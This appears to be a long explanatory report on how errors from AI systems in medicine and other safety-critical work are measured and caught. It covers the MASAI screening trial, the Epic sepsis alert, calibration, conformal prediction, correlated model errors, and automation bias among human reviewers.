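Ahuja judged each combination by two standards. The demonstration standard required a tool to get everything right in a single run on a single case, which is roughly what managers see when a supplier presents a product. The production standard required at least 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats, identical output for identical input, citations that really appeared in the source, and stated confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of at least 0.7. Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration standard and only 32 met the production standard. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration standard, 22 failed production at least partly on accuracy. The other three failed only because they gave different answers to the same input, which a single run cannot show.

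Ahuja measured the review burden by setting a 1% limit on remaining errors, choosing a confidence threshold using half of the cases, and applying it to the other half. The plain tools had a review burden of 100% because reviewers could not tell which outputs to skip. With citations and stated confidence, the burden fell to about 49%, although accuracy was slightly lower (94.8% compared with 96.2%). The tools that checked their own work had a burden of 44% but took more than twice as long as the plain tools.

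The results are too close to rank the versions with and without self-checking. Errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 combinations with self-checking and in 17 of 20 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Ahuja calls self-checking the only version that failed to keep errors within the limit, but the version without it also failed in three combinations, which would be worrying in any safety-critical role.

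The study has other limits. Ahuja, an independent researcher working alone, based the production standard on one practitioner's view of what a regulated company needs. Four of the six tasks used artificial documents, which are cleaner than real ones. One answer key was wrong at first, so two models lost marks for correct answers until Ahuja noticed an implausible result. No human reviewers took part, so the calculation in effect assumes that a person corrects every error in whatever they check.

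A 1% limit on errors would also be useless in the screening example, because an AI that never flagged anyone would meet it. A hospital would need a separate, much lower limit on misses. That would add review work, but no one could calculate how much from financial documents.

The study's reasoning about labour is more useful. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand and checking the AI's version takes 3. The tool then saves 27 minutes per task even if people check every output. If checking takes 25 minutes because the reviewer has to think the whole problem through again, checking every output saves only 5 minutes per task, while checking 49% of them saves almost 18 on average. Stated confidence is therefore most useful in work that calls for judgement, as medical diagnosis often does.

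### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a way to reduce radiologists' workload in real breast screening. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

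Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the results of the screening itself.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |

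Radiologists in the programme did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. Those benefits would outweigh the extra false alarms under any plausible weighting of the two.

To count misses, researchers wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, since the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the result narrowly met that limit.

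The same paper reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, a statistically significant improvement. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to find. Screening with AI found 76 more, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore presumably have been found at a later screening or would never have caused harm. Finding a dangerous cancer one round earlier can save a life, but treating a harmless one injures the patient, even though the table counts its detection as a success.

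There is some evidence that many of the extra cancers mattered. Hernstrom and colleagues found that most were invasive, though generally small and not yet in the lymph nodes, and about half of the extra non-invasive ones were of the most aggressive grade. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer large tumours. But according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, the trial did not assess long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. The trial supports replacing many second readings with AI, but not removing the remaining reader, which the researchers didn't test.

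### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals that install an AI system without measuring its errors locally can end up with one that misses most cases and still raises many false alarms. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient record software, released an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alert at the University of Michigan's hospital, where sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 stays. The system raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of the total.

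The AUC of Epic's sepsis model was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting signs that doctors have already noticed the problem.

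A high proportion of false alarms can be acceptable. In the screening example, the AI is well worth using even though only one flag in twelve is right. Sepsis kills many of its victims, so checking eight patients to find one case could be worthwhile too. The sepsis alert's worse failing was that it added little to existing care. Most of the 843 patients had received antibiotics in time anyway, and the alert picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not. The hospital therefore got one potentially useful warning for every 38 alerts. A hospital should compare an alert with the care its patients would have received without it.

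The cost of false alarms can also grow faster than their number, because a nurse who has answered 30 needless alerts is likely to respond more slowly to the next. Some false alarms eventually cause staff to miss real problems.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems. The new version did better than the original at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 out of 100 at one site to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly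 wrong. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 still had the old one.

These percentages count each patient once, but the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint covering 31,951 hospital stays, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the second version was correct for 14.5% of the patients it flagged but for only 4% of its individual warnings. A hospital estimating the cost of staff time needs the 4% figure if a nurse has to answer every warning, and the 14.5% figure if the software sends no more warnings about a patient after the first.

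### Putting a price on a life

The $100,000 cost of a miss in the screening example partly reflects deaths. Governments also put a price on deaths, though many people object to this, using the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and that amount is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation uses a figure of about $13 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This is a price for small reductions in risk across a large group, so it doesn't imply that anyone would accept $13 million to be killed, or that a rescue team should abandon a trapped miner once the rescue has cost that much.

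The dollar value placed on a miss can decide whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose one miss in ten is fatal. At $100,000 per miss, the hospital is valuing a life at no more than $1 million, and checking every output pays only if doctors catch more than 20 of the 50 misses. At $13 million a life, a miss costs at least $1.3 million, and checking pays if doctors catch two. At $1.3 million per miss, the AI at its present threshold would cost $67 million, more than the $50 million for giving everyone follow-up tests. If checks caught half of the misses, the AI and the checks together would cost $37 million.

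Defenders of pricing reply that every safety budget implies a price for a life, even if nobody writes it down. A hospital that refuses to spend $2 million on checks that would prevent two deaths has decided that saving a life is worth less than spending $1 million elsewhere. Hidden prices also tend to vary. If one department spends $5 million for each death it prevents while another turns down a measure that would prevent deaths at $500,000 each, moving $5 million from the first to the second would save nine more people. The ALARP rule already requires British employers to make such comparisons.

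This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a hospital can avoid trading money against lives, but a weaker one to people who object to particular prices. Poor people can afford to pay less than rich people to avoid a risk, so basing the value of a life on what each group would pay would justify putting dangerous machines in poor districts. Using one average figure for everyone avoids this, but only because officials have decided on moral grounds to ignore part of what the surveys and wage data measure.

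Expected cost also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. The hospital pays for the $20 checks, while patients and their families suffer most of the harm from a miss. If the hospital counts only its own losses, such as compensation claims, it might put the cost of a miss at $30,000, and then checking every output would not save it money even if the doctors caught every miss. A consistent calculation can therefore still favour the people who made it. Expected cost also gives the same total for one accident that kills 100 people as for 100 accidents that kill one person each, although the HSE applies a stricter limit to the single large accident.

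These problems are a reason to publish the weights given to misses and false alarms, because patients can't challenge a threshold without knowing how bad it assumes a miss is. Often they don't need to agree on an exact weight. In the screening example, they only have to accept that missing a disease is more than 80 times as bad as a false alarm to choose the AI over the doctors.

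## Detecting wrong outputs automatically

The hospital group in the screening example could save most of its checking costs if the AI's mistakes were concentrated among its least confident outputs. The AI's error rate doesn't show whether they are. Some errors are silent, meaning they come with no sign that anything is wrong.

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, all but one with an X-ray or other image. The systems passed only 47 of the 224 evaluations. The researchers had chosen cases they expected to mislead AI, so the pass rate doesn't show how the systems would perform on ordinary patients. But the failing answers were fluent and expressed no uncertainty, even though hard cases are where a warning would be most useful.

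### Accuracy, calibration and detectability

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. A system is well calibrated if 90% of the outputs to which it gives 90% confidence are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. Detectability is how well that confidence, or any other available signal, separates wrong outputs from right ones. One measure of this is the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half.

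Suppose three systems each produce 1,000 outputs.

| Invented system | Accuracy | Well calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives every output a confidence of 95% | 95% | Yes | 0.50 |
| B gives 800 outputs 100%, all of them right, and 200 outputs 75%, of which 150 are right | 95% | Yes | 0.92 |
| C gives its 800 right outputs 99% and its 200 wrong ones 98% | 80% | No | 1.00 |

A's confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to check. C is the least accurate of the three and its probabilities are far too high, but a reviewer who checked every answer given a probability below 99% would find all of its mistakes without checking any correct answers. A and B are equally accurate, so a hospital that asks suppliers only about accuracy can't tell them apart.

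### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and hands over the rest, usually to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the penalties for errors and rejections.

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. The remaining error, which researchers call selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and its operators try three thresholds.

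| Outputs answered | Wrong answers among them | Coverage | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 800 | 8 | 80% | 1% |
| 500 | 2 | 50% | 0.4% |

The improvement comes entirely from detectability. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, handing over 200 outputs would remove about ten of the mistakes, and 5% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) states more exactly that lowering coverage is sure to reduce the remaining error if more confident outputs are more often right.

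To choose between the three thresholds, the operators need to know how bad a wrong answer is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines coverage and remaining error in a single score. If *C* is the number of right answers, *E* the number of wrong ones, *N* the number of questions and *τ* the required confidence, then

utility = [(1 − *τ*)*C* − *τE*] / *N*

A right answer scores 1 − *τ*, a wrong one scores −*τ*, and a case handed over scores zero. If one wrong answer cancels out the benefit of 99 right ones, *τ* is 0.99. The average score over 1,000 cases is then −0.04 if the system answers all of them, zero if it answers 800, and 0.003 if it answers 500. With 800 answered, only 1% of the answers are wrong, yet the operators would do just as well to hand over every case.

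### Confidence scores

The error signal that takes the least extra computation is a probability the model already produces. An image classifier assigns one to each possible label, and a language model assigns one to each word it might produce next. These raw probabilities are often too high, so engineers correct them using cases with known answers. Platt scaling, a method the National Academies describe, passes the raw score through a curve with only two adjustable numbers, so it needs very little data. Temperature scaling extends this to systems with many possible labels.

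This kind of correction improves calibration but does little to make wrong outputs easier to detect. A curve that always rises keeps the outputs in the same order, and no curve can separate system A's outputs, because they all have the same score.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested two signals for detecting wrong answers to science questions from a small language model, Qwen-7B. One was the average probability of the words in the answer, and the other was the result of asking the model to check its answer. When at most 10% of the answers given were allowed to be wrong, the model could answer fewer than 1% of the questions using average probability and 46% using the self-check.

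Self-checking helped much less on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. At 80% coverage, it reduced the remaining error only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while adding up the words' log-probabilities instead of averaging them reduced it to 37.5%. If a model has learned a misconception, that misconception can both produce a wrong answer and lead the self-check to accept it. The exact percentages don't apply to the much larger models now in use, and stated confidence roughly halved the review burden in Ahuja's financial tasks. But operators have to measure how well confidence works on their own task before they rely on it.

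### Inputs outside the operational domain

Confidence scores are especially unreliable for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A classifier has to divide its probability among the labels it was trained on, even when none of them fits the object. The National Academies therefore want two further detectors. A domain detector checks whether conditions such as location and weather are within the system's limits. A novelty detector checks for unfamiliar things that can appear even within those limits, such as a new type of vehicle.

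To train a domain detector, engineers collect examples of all the ways the system could leave its domain. They then have to set the detector's threshold so that it catches almost every departure without raising too many false alarms. A novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of familiar ones, and raises an alarm if the difference is large enough.

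Novelty detection can miss unfamiliar inputs because a network learns to represent only the features it needed in training. Suppose everyone in the freight yard tug's training pictures was standing or walking. The network would not have needed to represent posture, so it might represent a kneeling person much as it represents a cart. The detector would then find nothing unusual, and the tug would treat the person as a familiar object.

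Testing has a similar problem, because engineers usually want to train the system on any new kinds of examples they collect, after which those examples are no longer new. They can keep some back for testing, but the measured error rate is valid only if those examples are typical of the inputs the system later receives. The National Academies point out that nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

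People can also take a system outside its domain by using it in an unplanned way. An artificial pancreas measures blood sugar and pumps insulin for people with type 1 diabetes, who have to tell it when they eat. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a detector for unannounced meals that turns glucose and insulin readings into an image and classifies it. The 1,555 meal images in the data came from only 55 snacks eaten by five patients. Even if the detector missed none of the 55, the zero-failure bound would show only that it misses fewer than about one in 18. The result would be weaker evidence about other patients, whose readings may look different.

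### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right answer. In a National Academies example with three photographs of fox squirrels, each photograph gets a set of labels that should contain the right one 99% of the time, and harder photographs get larger sets.

To obtain a 99% guarantee, engineers might proceed as follows:

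1. They take 999 cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. They give each case a score for how badly the model's probabilities fit the right answer.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 990th as a cut-off.
4. For a new case, they score every possible label and keep those at or below the cut-off.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 1,000th, so it has a 99% chance of being among the first 990. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets of labels. A hospital could accept the answer when the set contains one label and send the case to a doctor when it contains several.

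Engineers can use a related method, conformal risk control, to choose the threshold for selective prediction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as keeping error within a limit while answering as many cases as possible.

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble past ones. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the 99% may no longer hold, and the method gives no warning. Engineers can recalibrate a system in use if they soon learn the right answers. A car's software can check its prediction of a pedestrian's path within seconds, but a cancer missed by a screening programme may take two years to discover.

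The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 0.5% of people have the disease, a screening system that never flagged anyone would satisfy the guarantee, because it would be right 99.5% of the time. The hospital can calibrate separately on people who have the disease, but it then needs at least 99 of them to guarantee 99%, which means screening about 20,000 people.

### Comparing repeated answers

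Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A consistency check involves asking the question several times and treating disagreement as a sign of error. This works well when the model is guessing. If it picks at random from four options, five attempts will all agree only one time in 256. But the check often misses a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model has a 95% chance of making the same mistake on each attempt, all five attempts will make it 77% of the time.

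*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found many shared mistakes when copies of one model each judged what a teammate was doing. Depending on the version, three copies of a Claude model were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were unrelated. When the teammate had received no hint, most answers were the option listed first, so the copies agreed because they shared a default rather than because they had evidence.

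Changing the form of a question may reveal more errors than repeating it. Sharma and colleagues gave their seven systems six of the cases in two forms, with and without multiple-choice options. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a system passed one form and failed the other, so a mismatch between its answers could have served as a warning. In another 24, the system failed both forms, and its two answers may well have agreed and given no warning.

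### A second model as judge

A judge is a second model that reads the question and the first model's output, then approves or rejects that output. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a data-analysis system in which models from one provider write the code and models from another can veto it. They report that these judges catch over 90% of errors before users see them, with an overhead of 38.6%.

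These figures come from the company that built the system. Any such percentage is too high if some errors escape both the critics and the users. In the paper's main example, the critics sent back work on invoices because numbers, dates or amounts were missing. An ordinary program can find an empty field, but a plausible wrong amount is much harder to notice.

AI models used as judges tend to accept the mistakes they would have made. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, marked models' answers to multiple-choice questions against the answers of another model, the judge. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own provider, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

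The result also depends heavily on how the judge's instructions define an error. In *One note in three* (2026), models checked 565 medical consultation notes written by three AI products. Changing only the review standard raised the share of notes with a flagged error from 28% to 97%. The checks cost about $530, less than a dollar per note, so a hospital could easily afford them, but it would still need people to decide which standard matches the errors that harm patients.

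### Monitors for physical limits

The simplest detectors don't use AI. A runtime monitor is an ordinary program that compares each output with a fixed limit and blocks anything beyond it. The insulin system that Ngabonziza and colleagues studied allows at most 2 units to correct high blood sugar. Engineers can verify such a limit by conventional methods, just as they can verify the laser scanner on the tug, and the limit still applies when the AI receives an unforeseen input.

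A monitor catches only the outputs that break its rule. An insulin dose of one unit may be within the limit and still be wrong for the patient. Several permitted doses can also add up to too much, unless another limit covers the total. An upper limit doesn't help after an unannounced meal, when the danger is too little insulin. Many outputs have no physical limit to check. "No cancer" is a possible answer for any scan, so a monitor can't detect when it is wrong.

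### Why rare errors defeat good detectors

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A detector catches 95% of the wrong outputs but also flags 1% of the right ones.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Right outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flag in 106 is a real error. The proportion is this low because AI errors are rare, as the condition being tested for often is in medical screening. Catching all 100 errors would hardly change it. For half the flags to be real errors, the detector would have to flag fewer than one correct output in 10,000. Improving the AI lowers the proportion further, since with only ten errors in a million outputs, the same detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each error it caught.

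Whether the detector is still useful depends on what happens after it flags an output. If a doctor checks each flagged output for $20, the checks cost about $2,100 per error found, far less than the $100,000 cost of a miss in the screening example. But if the outputs are images from a car's camera that takes ten per second, a million of them cover only 28 hours. The detector would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and a car that braked each time would be dangerous.

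The 95% detection rate is also hard to establish. If a detector catches 95 of 100 known errors in testing, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Testers would have to check a million outputs to collect those 100 errors from ordinary use.

A second detector could check only the 10,094 flagged outputs. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would flag about 90 of the real errors and only 100 of the false alarms, so almost half of the remaining flags would be right. But two detectors often make the same mistakes.

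### Why redundancy disappoints

Engineers often protect a system by having two channels do the same job, so that an accident happens only if both fail. As the earlier example of a camera and a radar showed, this helps much less when the same inputs defeat both. A gap in shared training data can have the same effect. If *p* is the failure rate of each channel and *β* the share of its failures with a cause that disables both, then

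chance that both fail = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands and a tenth of its failures have a common cause, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. A third channel would hardly help if the same causes disabled it too. Even if only one in 1,000 of each channel's failures had a common cause, the two would fail together twice as often as independent channels.

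In studies, language models often share far more than a tenth of their failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gave missions to pairs of AI agents, including pairs that ran on the same model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) counted how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same mathematics problem. The table compares these results with those of the seven systems in *ClinEdge*.

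| Measurement | All wrong together | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*: two agents on the same model | 36.3% of missions | 14.6% |
| Sharma and colleagues: seven systems on hard medical cases | 34% (11 of 32 cases) | 19% |
| Chen: 67 models on mathematics problems | 5.2% (17 of 330 problems) | Practically zero |

When the first agent failed a mission, the second also failed it about 92% of the time. Agents from different vendors shared fewer failures, but still far more than chance would produce.

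Chen's result is striking because even a forecast that allowed for how often each pair of models failed together was only 2.3%. The count is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 problems may also have faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong at once. In the medical cases, part of the excess arises because some cases are harder for every system. It can still do harm, because a second opinion is most valuable in a hard case. All seven systems missed the same second fracture in one hip X-ray.

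Models often fail on the same questions and give the same wrong answers. In one of the datasets that Kim and colleagues examined, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

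Some of this agreement arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs of models still shared more wrong answers than chance would explain. They also estimated how similar two models were by measuring how well a compression program could shrink their writing together. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar. Estimating similarity this way could help engineers choose a second model, though Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether such a choice makes a combined system more reliable.

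Shared mistakes also weaken voting. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) warns that advisers with similar errors can be unanimously wrong more often than independent advisers would be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it. Models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

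*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found the same weakness in groups of three medical models, where many of the high-risk errors were unanimous. A hospital that sent a doctor only the cases where the models disagreed would miss all of these errors.

People's errors seem to overlap less than AI models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The models tested are no longer the latest, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to overlap less.

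Redundancy works better when the channels fail for different reasons. The National Academies suggest adding radar and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, because they can work well when a camera fails to recognise an object. But heavy fog can impair both the camera and the lidar.

### What the National Academies ask of components

The National Academies list four properties that researchers should improve before machine learning is fit for safety-critical use. Current methods provide each only in part.

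| Property | What the component should do | What current methods offer |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Measure its uncertainty for each input, so that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy | Calibrated scores and conformal sets, which are right on average if conditions stay the same |
| Competence | Detect inputs that it has not learned to handle | Domain and novelty detectors, which make errors of their own |
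| Traceability | Let engineers trace an error to the training data or to a departure from the operational domain | Explanation tools that take a lot of labour |
| Robustness | Stay accurate under a known range of disturbances | Mathematical proofs for small networks and simple disturbances |

Methods for handling uncertainty are best developed for simple outputs such as labels. But a surgeon may need to know how far the edge of a tumour could be from where the software draws it, and a self-driving car needs the range of paths that every nearby cyclist might take. The National Academies say there is still no general way to represent or calibrate uncertainty about these more complex outputs.

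None of the detection methods can trace an error to its cause. When a scan is flagged, the hospital knows that the answer is doubtful, but engineers can't prevent the same mistake next time without knowing what caused it. Some tools for tracing errors highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and others look for the training examples responsible. The National Academies consider tracing an error virtually impossible so far for the largest models, which learn from enormous amounts of data.

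Robustness is also a property of the network itself, so a monitor that checks outputs can limit the damage when the network fails but can't make it more robust. Researchers can prove that some small networks give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly, but snow on a road changes an image in ways that are much harder to define.

Since components will keep making errors, the National Academies want the whole system to act more cautiously when it is uncertain. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches until its cameras can identify the object, and at night it could turn up its headlights. Screening software can't take a closer look, so the hospital has to send scans with uncertain results to a doctor.

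## Detecting wrong outputs by human review

Sending a doubtful scan to a doctor helps only if the doctor notices what the AI got wrong. Companies and regulators often respond to worries about AI errors by keeping "a human in the loop", a person who checks outputs before they take effect or can step in afterwards. This assumes the reviewer has enough time, information and skill to judge the output, the authority to overrule it, and a reason to check carefully. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review can continue in name after reviewers lose the time, evidence or authority to do it.

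### The arithmetic of the pair

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *h* the share of its right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Then

remaining error = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

Suppose for now that the reviewer never overrules a correct output. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 2% of the final results are wrong. The maker then improves the AI so that it is wrong in only 3% of cases. The reviewer comes to trust it and now catches only 20% of its errors, so 2.4% of the final results are wrong, more than before the AI improved. To keep the final error rate at 2%, the reviewer would have to catch a third of the errors.

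Overruling right outputs can do as much damage. If the reviewer of the first AI overruled more than about 3% of its right outputs, accepting every output without review would produce fewer errors.

The fall from 60% to 20% is invented, but experiments show several ways in which a reviewer's catch rate can drop.

### Looking for something that is rarely there

Reviewers of a good AI see very few errors, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images made of overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that some misses in such experiments may be hasty button presses, but *The message matters* cites research that found the same effect among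 expert mammographers in a clinic.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people could still tell targets from non-targets about as well as before, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. This shift was about as large in professionals as in novices.

A hypothetical example shows how serious this can be. Suppose a viewer's impressions of how suspicious images look follow a bell curve, with images that contain a target averaging three standard deviations higher than the rest. A viewer who reports a target whenever the impression is above the midpoint between the two averages misses 7% of the targets and raises false alarms on 7% of the other images. If the viewer raises the threshold by one standard deviation, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 0.6%.

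With 100 targets among 10,000 images, the higher threshold cuts total mistakes from about 670 to about 90, so it makes sense for a viewer who wants to be right as often as possible. But if a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the screening example, the higher threshold roughly triples the harm.

The true effect may be smaller than the published average. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, and few reviewers get such immediate feedback at work.

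But real errors can be much rarer than one in 100. The AI in the screening example clears 94,575 people, 50 of them wrongly, so a doctor who rechecks everyone it clears sees a case the AI missed about once in 1,900 scans. At 80 scans a day, that is about once every 24 working days. If the AI detected 99% of cases, it would be about once a year. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players had nothing at stake, but the cases the AI missed would be even rarer, at about 0.05% of the scans the doctor rechecks.

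Telling reviewers to look more carefully is unlikely to solve this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have tried showing people which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at, making them wait before answering, and filming them as they searched. None of these reliably reduced people's tendency to miss targets that rarely appear.

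### When the AI gives wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

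| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that these figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose how often it would be wrong. The left-hand column also shows performance with correct suggestions rather than with none, so the drop overstates the harm of a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion.

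A newer experiment tested the same readers with and without a commercial AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers. A hospital that relied on the unaided figure would expect readers to miss 29 of every 100 cancers the AI missed, but readers using the AI would miss 61. A reviewer's catch rate therefore has to be measured in tests where the reviewer can see the AI's output.

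The readers coped better with the AI's false alarms. On healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, they were correct 39% of the time, compared with 21% unaided. They seem to have dismissed many of the marks, which they could not do when the AI missed a cancer and left no mark. The experiment was small, with only 14 cancers that the AI had missed, and cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the readers' mistakes. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

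Doctors make similar mistakes with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Researchers randomly gave half of the doctors unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

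About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors who had the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors, but the study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped.

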